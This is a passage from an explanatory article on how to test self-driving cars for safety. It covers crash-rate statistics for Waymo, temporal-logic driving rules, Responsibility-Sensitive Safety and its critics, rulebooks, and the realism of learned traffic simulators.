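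| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 41 million miles | 11 billion miles |

These figures assume that the human rate is known exactly and that the test miles are like those the system will drive later. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a company could collect easy miles on empty roads, which would provide little evidence of safety.

### A software update resets the count

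The miles also count only for the version of the software that drove them. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, testing has to start again after a change to a single line of the planning code, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure. This is probably excessive for many changes. An engineer may know, for example, that a new line only runs in car parks. But that knowledge comes from reading the code, so it isn't available to someone who treats the system as a black box, or even to the engineer after a large neural network is retrained.

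Simulation helps most here, since a tester can repeat the same runs on every new version. At 25 miles per hour, 275 million miles is about two billion runs of 20 seconds. With 10,000 simulators running in real time, that takes 46 days, and the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20% improvement would take more than five years. Simulators can be faster, and O'Kelly and colleagues report that theirs runs at up to 30 times real time per processor. Liu and colleagues nevertheless consider it impractical to simulate enough miles by brute force. So a company with a lot of computers could reach the smaller targets, but hardly after every update. The result would also be a failure probability in simulated traffic, which is useful only if the traffic and the simulated car are realistic.

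### The curse of rarity

Sampling can expose an unsafe driving system in relatively few simulated miles. Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, crashes about three times per thousand miles in their simulator, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Plain Monte Carlo could measure such a rate to within 20% in about 32,000 miles. Each tenfold reduction in the crash rate multiplies the miles needed for the same relative precision by ten.

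Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the rarity of safety-critical events causes problems well beyond testing. These events are so rare, and occur in situations with so many variables, that most driving data contain very little information about them. A system that learns from driving data therefore gets fewer useful examples as it improves.

Liu and Feng make this precise with a theorem about training. To train a network, a program repeatedly uses a batch of examples to estimate how to adjust the parameters. Suppose one example in a million is safety-critical, and the ordinary ones cancel out on average, so they add only noise. Under the theorem, the variance of the estimate is at least a million times what it would be if the program set the contributions of all ordinary examples to zero. Liu and Feng also assume that an example's typical influence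 doesn't depend on whether it is critical, which they expect to be roughly true early in training.

Liu and Feng describe the growth as exponential, but they measure rarity by the exponent, so an event with probability 10⁻⁶ has rarity 6. In terms of the probability p, the growth is proportional to 1/p, as in the zero-failure bound.

Testers could reduce the number of runs by sampling dangerous disturbances more often, but this is difficult when there are many variables. The number of runs plain Monte Carlo needs doesn't depend on whether x contains two numbers or 200, but to sample dangerous disturbances more often, a tester has to know which combinations of those 200 numbers are dangerous. Methods that attempt this can become very inefficient in complex traffic, and a later section covers them.

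### What 271 million driverless miles show

When Kalra and Paddock made their calculation, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, the robotaxi company Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers over the same distance, or about 3 crashes compared with an expected 58.

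The distance happens to be almost exactly the 275 million miles in the zero-failure bound, but that bound requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo's headline figure combines deaths with serious injuries. The evidence is strong for two other reasons. Crashes in this combined category are about 20 times as frequent in Waymo's benchmark as deaths are in the US figure, and the 95% improvement is large enough to detect without billions of miles. With only 3 crashes, the true rate remains uncertain, but a 95% interval for the count reaches no higher than 9, or 15% of the benchmark.

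The benchmark is a bigger source of doubt than the count, because Waymo has to report almost any contact, while people fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo partly corrects for this in its figures for all injury crashes. It also adjusts its benchmarks to match where in each city its cars drive most.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, made an independent comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways, was 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68%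 lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). The mileage figure came from Waymo, because no rule requires companies to publish it.

The results differ by city:

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 |
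| Austin | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 |

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, and it reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. The early Austin figure is therefore not evidence of a problem, but it shows that a fleet's first half-million miles in a new city are too few to estimate its crash rate precisely.

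Estimates of the human crash rate in San Francisco differ widely. For injury crashes, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, partly because they included Oakland and other surrounding areas and did not correct for unreported crashes. Waymo does much better than human drivers on either benchmark, but a system only 20% better than human drivers could look better or worse than them depending on which benchmark an analyst chose.

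Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28% of crashes of several companies' driverless cars involved an injury, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. The share was 44% for occupied driverless cars, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

I think the evidence as a whole shows that Waymo's cars have crashed much less often than human drivers in the places where they have operated. It doesn't show how often they would crash in a new city or how often another company's cars crash, and Teoh and colleagues warn against extending their results to either. The crash rate is also an average over years of changing software. The fleet drove about 220 million of its miles after the end of 2024. At that pace, it would need nearly two years to drive 275 million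 miles with any one version.

This kind of evidence can only be gathered after deployment, because it comes from driverless miles. Test miles with a supervisor at the wheel are a partial substitute, but whenever the supervisor takes over, engineers have to work out whether the car would have crashed. Waymo calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and uses a safety case to judge whether its system is ready. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe in its domain. In 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, its cars drove about 74,000 miles there without a human driver. Even without a crash, those miles would only have been enough to show that the rate was below about 40 crashes per million miles, ten times the human rate in the IIHS study.

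## Can safe driving be written as an explicit objective?

The simplest objective is "no collision". A system can fail it without doing anything wrong, as in the example of the lorry at the red light. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that forbidding the car from ever being where it could not escape another driver's mistake "amounts to staying in the parking lot". A car that stays there meets the objective, and so does one that dangerously overtakes a cyclist at 60 km/h with 10 cm to spare.

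A second rule, such as "the car reaches its destination within ten minutes", can rule out the parked car. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) collects 19 such rules from earlier work, covering collisions, clearance, speed limits, progress and comfort, and expresses each as a formula.

### A driving rule as a formula

The usual language for such rules is signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004. A formula combines comparisons such as "gap ≥ 20" using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. G[0,4] means "at every moment from 0 to 4 seconds", and F[0,4] means "at some moment from 0 to 4 seconds".

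Take the rule that whenever the car in front is less than 20 m away, the ego vehicle must drive at 10 m/s or less. For a run of four seconds it becomes:

G[0,4] (gap ≥ 20 or speed ≤ 10)

Donzé and Maler added a way to compute robustness from the formula in 2010. Each comparison contributes its margin, here gap − 20 and 10 − speed. "Or" takes the larger margin and "and" the smaller. G takes the smallest value over time, and F the largest. The robustness of this rule is therefore:

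min over t of max(gap(t) − 20, 10 − speed(t))

Here is an invented run in which the ego vehicle slows down behind a car travelling at 6 m/s, with one reading per second:

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Gap − 20 | 10 − speed | Larger margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 39 | 16 | 19 | −6 | 19 |
| 1 | 30 | 14 | 10 | −4 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 | 12 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 9 | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
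| 4 | 16.5 | 7 | −3.5 | 3 | 3 |

The smallest number in the last column is 1, so the run satisfies the rule with a robustness of 1. This value depends only on the speed at second 3. Small changes to other readings have no effect unless another margin becomes the smallest. Robustness has a kink where the smallest margin switches, but *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that robustness has no jumps as long as the margins have none. The jumps in the previous section therefore come from the driving system or the simulator, not the formula.

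Kinks cause problems for optimisation methods that follow derivatives. A common remedy replaces max and min with smooth approximations, but *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Han, Verhagen and Tumova, 2025) shows that the resulting error is unavoidable in general. For the run above, a widely used approximation gives 0.60 instead of 1 when its sharpness parameter is 1. A larger parameter reduces the error but eventually makes the computation unstable. The paper also gives an exact smooth version, which adds variables and constraints. It suits a planner that knows the equations of motion, but a tester with a black-box simulator has no such equations to give the solver.

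Robustness also depends on the units, because it compares metres with metres per second. If we measure speed in km/h, the limit becomes 36 and every speed margin grows by a factor of 3.6. The margin at second 3 is then 3.6, so the smallest number in the last column is now 3, from the gap at second 2. The run still passes, but a search that looks for failures by lowering robustness would now try to shrink the gap instead of raising the speed.

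Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, describe a worse case, a rule that combines road speed with engine speed. Engine speed is in the thousands, so its margin can completely hide the road-speed margin. Their method tries to violate one part of the rule at a time, chosen according to where the search has been making progress, so it never compares the two margins. Changing the units had almost no effect on its results.

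### Measuring how close a run came to a crash

The smallest gap during the run is a poor margin for "no collision" because 2 m is plenty in a car park but very little on a motorway. Testers often use one of two proxies that account for speed. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, and required deceleration is the constant braking that would just prevent a crash. If the car in front holds its speed, the required deceleration is Δv²/(2g) for a gap g and a closing speed Δv.

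| Situation | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approaching a slower car in town | 20 m | 10 m/s | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| Approaching a stationary queue on a motorway | 60 m | 30 m/s | 2 s | 7.5 m/s² |
| Following closely on a motorway, both cars at 30 m/s | 5 m | 0 | infinite | 0 |

The first two situations have the same time to collision, but one needs moderate braking and the other needs harder braking than many cars can manage on a wet road, so required deceleration is the better measure here. The UN cut-in formula from the first section is a condition on the time to collision, but in effect it limits required deceleration.

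Both proxies fail in the third situation because they are calculated as if the car in front will hold its speed. If it brakes hard instead, a crash is almost certain. Chang and colleagues assume that vehicles will hold their speed but that pedestrians and cyclists will stop suddenly. Even a simple measure of distance to a crash therefore depends on a prediction about what other people will do.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

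Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces that prediction with a worst case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who developed it at the car technology company Mobileye, present it as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. They start from five rules of common sense:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
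3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can prevent a crash without causing another, do it.

For the first rule, suppose the rear car drives at v_r and the front car at v_f. The front car suddenly brakes at up to a_front. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may even be accelerating at up to a_acc, and then brakes at a_rear or more. The smallest safe distance is

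d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)²/(2·a_rear) − v_f²/(2·a_front)

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The safe distance is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 = 79 m. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 80.1 m and the safe distance to 39 m. At 30 m/s, these distances are gaps of 2.6 and 1.3 seconds, one longer and one shorter than the two-second rule recommends.

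The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is an induction over time, starting from a safe distance. No crash can happen while the distance remains safe. If it becomes unsafe, it equals d_min at that moment, and the rear car must begin its "proper response", which is to accelerate at no more than a_acc during the response time and then brake at a_rear or more. Since d_min is exactly the distance this response needs, the cars do not touch before the distance is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off until the distance is safe. The same argument then applies from that point, so the proof covers a journey of any length.

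When several cars are nearby, the ego vehicle calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the definitions to sideways movement, oncoming traffic, junctions and pedestrians. They also prove that on a road with parallel lanes, no collisions would occur if every car complied.

These proofs were done by hand, and Roohi and colleagues found several inconsistencies when they restated the definitions more strictly. Five years later, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the rules for driving in line and used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and motion, to prove that they prevent collisions.

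### The argument over the parameters

In the worked case, choosing a braking rate of 4 or 6 m/s² changed the safe distance by a factor of two. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that such figures are uncertain. The front car may have better brakes or tyres than its maker fitted, and its maximum braking also depends on the driver's leg strength. Worn or overheated brakes, a puddle, a slope or a bend can reduce the ego vehicle's braking. Ice or a spilled load (slime eels, in one of their examples) can also change conditions halfway through the manoeuvre.

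For two cars travelling at 25 m/s, the calculated safe distance depends on how hard each can brake. It is 40.5 m if the ego vehicle can brake at 0.6 g or more (g is about 9.8 m/s²) and the front car at up to 1 g. If the ego vehicle is on ice and the front car is not, it is 695 m. Nobody would accept a car that always kept 695 m away, but keeping only 40.5 m gives no guarantee on ice.

Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss some collisions. Its original derivation assumes that the front car may brake harder than the rear car, and it compares only where the two would come to rest. If the rear car has the better brakes, they can collide while both are still braking. With the braking figures in the worked case swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the original formula permits a gap of zero, whereas the corrected version requires 1.9 m.

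Defenders of RSS accept that its parameters are assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that a higher a_front covers more real cars but makes the ego vehicle more timid. If a_front were infinite, the ego vehicle would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet roads or snow. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sees RSS more as a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than as a way to tell a car how to drive.

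Koopman and colleagues propose something similar in more detail. They would divide the operational design domain into many small ones, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and prove safety separately in each. The car would then have to estimate which one it is in. This keeps the proofs and gives reasonable distances on dry roads, but the guarantee depends on the car estimating correctly. Intel, which owns Mobileye, funded the research and employed Weast, one of Koopman's colleagues on the paper.

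The defence is convincing but incomplete. When regulators choose a_front, they also choose how many crashes to tolerate in exchange for traffic that flows, and they can't derive that choice from the mathematics. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes the same point about the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving, which depends on what a particular society accepts.

### Traffic law and its exceptions

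Traffic law does not fully settle these choices. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) calls its rules "fuzzy and not well defined". The paper translates the law for dual carriageways into temporal logic and checks the result on recorded traffic.

Such a translation involves many small decisions. One of Chang and colleagues' rules requires the ego vehicle to stay on the correct side of the road. Applying it to the centre of the car instead of its whole outline changed 69 of their verdicts about which of two paths was better. For clearance, they had to decide whether to count only the closest approach or add up all the moments when the car was too close. Adding them up penalises a car more heavily if it is always slightly too close to others.

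The law also has exceptions, many of them unwritten. A driver may cross a solid line to avoid hitting someone, so a system that treats every rule as absolute will sometimes have no permitted action left. When Chang and colleagues searched for failures of two simple driving systems, between 77% and 99% of the runs in each group of tests broke at least one rule. The tester therefore needs to know which violations matter more, because checking whether a system satisfies every rule is not a useful test.

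### Which rule gives way

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy specified how its cars should drive. It used a rulebook, which is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives a run a score of zero if the run complies, and a higher score the worse the violation. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above it. For harm, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to people's bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision at least slows down first.

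One run is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some rule of higher priority. The ranking of rules can be incomplete. If nobody has ranked lane-keeping against clearance, two runs may be incomparable, and the manufacturer is free to choose between them.

Many contests and benchmarks instead combine everything into a weighted score, so enough comfort or progress can make up for a collision. A strict order of priorities rules that out but can give equally odd results. If clearance ranks above progress, then whenever the car is too close to something, gaining one more centimetre justifies an hour's delay.

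A single number also can't represent a strict priority order between two continuous measures without losing information. Chang and colleagues get a single error value only by ignoring how badly a run breaks each rule. Each broken rule adds 2^m to the error, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. If the rules are completely ordered, breaking the top rule therefore adds more than breaking all the others together.

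Choosing the order of the rules is harder. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues gave a test car's planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 m ahead, one driving the wrong way in the car's own lane and the other in the oncoming lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the oncoming lane, because that path left more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the test car's fault took priority over avoiding those that others caused, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way driver at a higher speed, because that collision would not be its fault.

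Censi and colleagues argue that such decisions about safety and liability priorities should come from national or global rules, set after public debate, rather than from engineers. They estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals". NuTonomy's system had about 15 at the time.

The order could come from people's judgements, but people disagree. Chang and colleagues compared their rulebook with human preferences between pairs of paths in 92 traffic situations, and it matched the majority preference in 80.9% of cases. A typical individual agreed with the majority in about 84%, so the rulebook was nearly as close to the consensus as one person is. Agreement rose to about 86% when they allowed a different order for each situation, but they measured this on the same data they used to choose the orders.

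In one of these situations, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The rulebook ranked swerving higher, which kept the car farther from them, but most people preferred the car to stay on course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. A formula that measures only distance can't express that judgement, because it has no term for who created the danger.

### What a careful driver would have prevented

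One way to assign responsibility is to ask whether a good human driver would have avoided the crash. UN Regulation 157 uses this idea of a "careful and competent" driver in its requirements, and researchers have written programs that model such a driver. One of these, the Fuzzy Safety Model, reacts after 0.75 s, then brakes at up to 4 m/s² if the risk is moderate and up to 6 m/s² if a crash is close. Its braking takes a moment to reach full strength. If a car cuts in 10 m/s slower than the ego vehicle, the modelled driver needs a gap of at least 15.8 m, made up of 7.5 m for reacting and 8.3 m for braking. The system in the first section, which reacted in 0.5 s, needed 13.3 m.

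Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, use such drivers to sort crashes in simulation. Their program, CARS, works as follows:

1. At every time step, a classifier estimates which nearby car poses the greatest threat to the ego vehicle, from 13 measurements such as distance and closing speed.
2. A neural network controls that car. It first learned to imitate recorded traffic, and further training then rewarded it for approaching and hitting the ego vehicle.
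3. After a crash, the program replays the other car's path exactly and lets a reference driver control the ego vehicle's speed.
4. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the program attributes the crash to the driving system.

CARS produced 408 crashes with a research planner in scenes from nuScenes, a set of recordings of city traffic. The Fuzzy Safety Model would have avoided 88.7% of them. Under the same test, three other programs that provoke crashes reached only 7% to 45%. Most of their crashes therefore gave little evidence against the driving system. The figure for CARS was 76.4% on Chinese motorways and 57.5% at German roundabouts. (These are shares of deliberately provoked crashes and don't show how often the planner would crash in ordinary traffic.)

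Xiao and colleagues repeated the check with a Japanese model of a careful driver and with a driver based on RSS. The careful driver would have avoided 79.7% of the 408 crashes, and the RSS driver 97.1%. All three drivers would have avoided 73.8%, and none would have avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, or about 98 crashes, whether the crash counts as avoidable depends on which reference driver the tester chose.

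The reference drivers can only brake along the ego vehicle's original path. A driver who also steered might have avoided more crashes, so 88.7% is a lower bound on the share that was physically avoidable. The lack of steering matters most at roundabouts, where cars approach from the side. The replay also assumes that the other car would not react to the ego vehicle's braking, and the tests included no pedestrians or cyclists.

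"Attributable" also has a narrower meaning here than in law. CARS trains the other car to cause a crash, and a court might well blame that car's driver even when a careful driver in the ego vehicle would have braked in time. RSS separates responsibility for a crash from the duty to avoid it. The car that cuts in recklessly is responsible, but under the fifth rule the ego vehicle must still prevent the crash if it safely can.

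### What remains after the rules are settled

Little of this is hard to compute. Each of Chang and colleagues' rules is a Python function that takes a finished run and returns a number, and comparing a car with a reference driver only requires replaying the scenario. The kinks and the choice of units make it harder to search for failures, but a tester can still judge a run. The disagreement is mostly about values: how hard a car may assume others will brake, how skilled the reference driver should be, and whether avoiding blame justifies a more severe crash. Regulators can decide these questions, and their answers may differ between countries.

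Even then, safety would be an explicit function only of the history s, whereas the cut-in formula expresses it in terms of the disturbance x. A tester would still have to run the simulator to find s, which would depend on how the simulated drivers behave.

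## How far can learned models of other road users be trusted?

In every simulation run, a behaviour model determines whether the car in the next lane cuts in, how small a gap it accepts and whether it slows down when the ego vehicle does. The model is part of f, but it also determines much of p, because its random outputs set how often each manoeuvre occurs. An error in the model can change both what happens in a run and how much weight that run gets.

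### Replay, rules and learned models

Log replay moves every other road user along a path recorded in real traffic. It is realistic until the ego vehicle behaves differently from the recording car. Suppose the recording car drove through a yellow light with another car close behind, and the driving system under test stops instead. The car behind follows its recorded path and hits the ego vehicle, although a real driver would probably have braked.

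Hand-written rules let the other cars react. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It sets a car's acceleration to

A·(1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (g*/g)²), where g* = g₀ + v·T + v·Δv/(2√(A·b))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, g the gap to the car in front and Δv the closing speed. The desired gap g* is the sum of a minimum gap g₀, the distance driven in time T, and an extra distance to allow for the closing speed. A is the car's maximum acceleration and b a comfortable braking rate.

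Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s, 20 m behind another, and its desired speed is 15 m/s. With g₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, A = 1.5 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², it accelerates at only 0.1 m/s² if both cars have the same speed. If it is closing in at 5 m/s, it brakes at 2.5 m/s².

Such rules are easy to inspect. But *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) finds that they are poor at reproducing how much individual drivers vary, even where they capture the overall flow of traffic. The formula above also has no random term, so it leaves out unpredictable lapses, such as a driver looking at a phone.

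Learned models take their behaviour from recordings. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, use a typical design, based on an earlier model called SMART:

1. Before training, a program sorts recorded motion into 2,048 typical movements, each half a second long.
2. A neural network takes in the map and the recent motion of everyone in the scene. For each road user, it computes a probability for each of the 2,048 movements.
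3. The simulator draws one movement per road user, moves everyone accordingly and repeats the process from the new positions.

A learned model of road users generates their movements one step at a time, as a language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time. Training raises the probability of the movements that real road users made. However, each sampled movement is slightly wrong, and the errors add up, so after a few seconds the simulated cars can be in positions that never occur in the recordings. Some developers therefore continue training in closed loop, where the model controls all road users and learns to steer them back towards their recorded paths.

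### The same system, a different failure probability

Suppose another driver on real roads cuts in hard once in 10⁵ miles, and the ego vehicle crashes in 1% of these cases. Hard cut-ins then cause 10⁻⁷ crashes per mile. If the behaviour model produces a hard cut-in only once in 10⁶ miles, the simulation estimates 10⁻⁸ crashes per mile, a tenth of the true rate. More runs reduce the random error in this estimate but don't correct the bias.

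An error of this size is hard to notice. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that one version of SMART was trained on 52 days of recordings. At 25 miles per hour, that is about 31,000 miles, in which we would expect 0.3 hard cut-ins in front of the recording car. Even if ten other moving cars were always in view, the recordings would contain only about three hard cut-ins in total. Three examples are too few to show whether the model's rate is right, let alone whether its cut-ins leave realistic gaps.

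A failure probability therefore depends on the behaviour model used, and a tester should report which one it was. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports results for five path planners separately for four kinds of surrounding traffic, including the Intelligent Driver Model and SMART. It also includes traffic models that a tester can set to be aggressive or cautious, though they do not always behave as set.

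### How the Sim Agents Challenge measures realism

The main public comparison of behaviour models is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, an entrant gets one second of recorded traffic and a map, and must simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. A good model should give a high probability to what happened. But each scene has only one recorded future, so nobody knows how likely the alternatives were.

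The score compares ten features of the motion, such as speed, distance to the nearest object and whether a collision occurs. For each road user and feature, the scoring program works as follows:

1. It collects the values from all 32 simulations (called rollouts) in a histogram. The version that Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) describe in *RLFTSim* has 20 bins.
2. At each moment, it looks up the share of simulated values in the same bin as the recorded value.
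3. It combines these shares in a geometric mean. If they were 0.4 at one moment and 0.1 at another, the result would be √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2.
4. It adds up the results for the ten features, using fixed weights.

For collisions, each rollout counts as a yes or a no. If a car did not crash in the recording but crashes in 3 of the 32 rollouts, its collision score is 29/32, or 0.91.

SMART-R1, a refined version of SMART, has the highest published score under the 2025 rules, 0.7858. *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists seven other learned models with scores between 0.781 and 0.786. Waymo is not holding a formal contest in 2026, but Waymo's *Challenges* states that the leaderboards remain open.

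Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, entered the rule-based simulator SUMO under the 2024 rules and got 0.653.

| Component | Weight in 2025 | SMART-R1 (2025 rules) | SMART (2024 rules) | SUMO (2024 rules) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion | 0.20 | 0.494 | 0.445 | 0.329 |
| Interaction with others | 0.45 | 0.811 | 0.805 | 0.715 |
| Keeping to the road and signals | 0.35 | 0.920 | 0.857 | 0.759 |
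| Combined | | 0.786 | 0.751 | 0.653 |

The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable. SMART scores 0.781 under the 2025 rules, so most of the difference between the SMART-R1 and SMART columns comes from the change in scoring. When both are scored under the same rules, SUMO reaches 87% of SMART's score with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, compared with SMART's 8 million. Part of the gap arises because SUMO's road maps have no driveways, so Liang had to park or coast the cars that were in driveways. That part has little to do with how SUMO's drivers behave.

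### What the score rewards

Collisions and leaving the road each have a weight of 0.25 in the total score. SMART-R1 scores over 0.95 on both, so these two features contribute 61% of its total. Cornelisse shows in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that, under this weighting, random driving scores 0.45 and 32 exact copies of the recorded future score 0.82 on scenes without recorded collisions or off-road driving. The useful range of scores is therefore much narrower than 0 to 1.

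Cornelisse then took 5,000 ordinary scenes and copied the recorded motion exactly, except for removing every collision and every departure from the road. The resulting traffic scored only 0.72 because the data contains errors. In a sample of the recordings, 4% of the paths contain a collision and 16% leave the road, and Cornelisse attributes almost all of the collisions to labelling errors. A model scores higher if it reproduces these collisions and departures. The score also ignores timing and severity, so one brief contact in a rollout lowers it as much as ten collisions.

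Pei and colleagues used the combined score itself as the reward in one stage of SMART-R1's training. SMART-R1 scores 0.004 higher than the original SMART, but closed-loop training without this reward already reaches 0.7846, so the reward added only about 0.001. An improvement that small could reflect better driving or a better fit to the labelling errors, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

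Developers also use a simpler measure, the average distance between a simulated path and the recorded one, usually for the closest of the 32 rollouts. It comes from motion prediction, where a model forecasts a path and nothing reacts to it. It is a poor guide to closed-loop behaviour. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that once a simulated car gets into a dangerous situation the real car never faced, returning abruptly to the recorded path may not be the most realistic response.

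Liang found that one model can match recorded paths more closely than another and still crash far more often. SUMO's paths were on average 5.8 m from the recorded ones, compared with 1.9 m for a learned model called TrafficBots. But when Liang extended the simulations to 60 seconds, the collision rate was 25% for TrafficBots and 0.5% for SUMO. SMART did well on both measures, with an error of 1.5 m and a collision rate of 0.4%, though it left the road nearly three times as often as SUMO. SUMO's low collision rate doesn't make it realistic, since its rules prevent most mistakes that human drivers make.

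### Adding a car that the model does not control

In the Sim Agents Challenge, the entrant's software controls every road user, including the ego vehicle. Waymo requires entrants to keep the ego vehicle's model separate so that a new driving system could in principle replace it, but the contest does not test what happens after such a replacement.

In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 4,393 recorded scenes. They ran each scene once with the learned model controlling every road user, including the ego vehicle, and again with the ego vehicle following its recorded path. Since that path is real, a realistic model should be able to handle it. They counted a scene as "confused" if replaying the path lowered the realism score by more than 0.05.

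| Model | Realism score | Confused scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TrafficBots | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

In one scene, the ego vehicle stopped at a yellow light and the simulated car behind drove into it. When TrafficBots controlled both cars, they passed through the light together. Schofield and colleagues attribute this to how the models learn. TrafficBots and GUMP trained in simulations where they controlled every car, so they could rely on the other cars to cooperate. SMART trained on recorded positions, so it always had to deal with cars it did not control.

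GUMP has a better realism score than TrafficBots but is confused twice as often, so the score doesn't reliably predict how well a model handles an unfamiliar car. The model with the best score was also the most robust, though. Schofield and colleagues partly fixed the problem in TrafficBots by letting a randomly chosen 10% of road users follow their recorded paths during training. This reduced its share of confused scenes to 7.2% and hardly changed its realism score.

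The test may exaggerate the problem, because a replayed ego vehicle can't react either. If a simulated car brakes in front of the replayed vehicle for a good reason, the replayed vehicle still hits it. Schofield and colleagues also did not test SMART-R1 or other leading models that developers have since trained further in closed loop, so the result for SMART may not apply to those models.

### Collisions every few miles

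Wang and colleagues checked all moving road users, including those the challenge doesn't score, for abnormal events. Over eight simulated seconds, collisions occurred in 15.1% of scenes with SMART, 15.7% with CAT-K (a version of SMART trained further in closed loop) and 36.3% with GUMP. Collisions also appeared in 5.2% of the recorded scenes, which is best read as labelling error.

These rates are far too high for estimating crash probabilities. With SMART, 3.1% of moving road users were in a collision, compared with 0.6% in the recordings. If the average speed was 25 miles per hour, the difference amounts to one collision for about every two miles that a car drives. Even if every real crash involves two cars, that is more than 70,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. (This is a rough comparison, since Waymo's recordings show busier traffic than the average road. Liang's much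 lower rates for SMART presumably reflect a different way of counting.)

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the recording car's limited view. If a driver brakes for an obstacle hidden behind a lorry, the recording shows the braking but not the obstacle, so the model learns that drivers sometimes stop for no reason. In one scene, the car ahead slowed down and disappeared from the recording after about four seconds. CAT-K copied the slowing and then stopped in the middle of an empty road.

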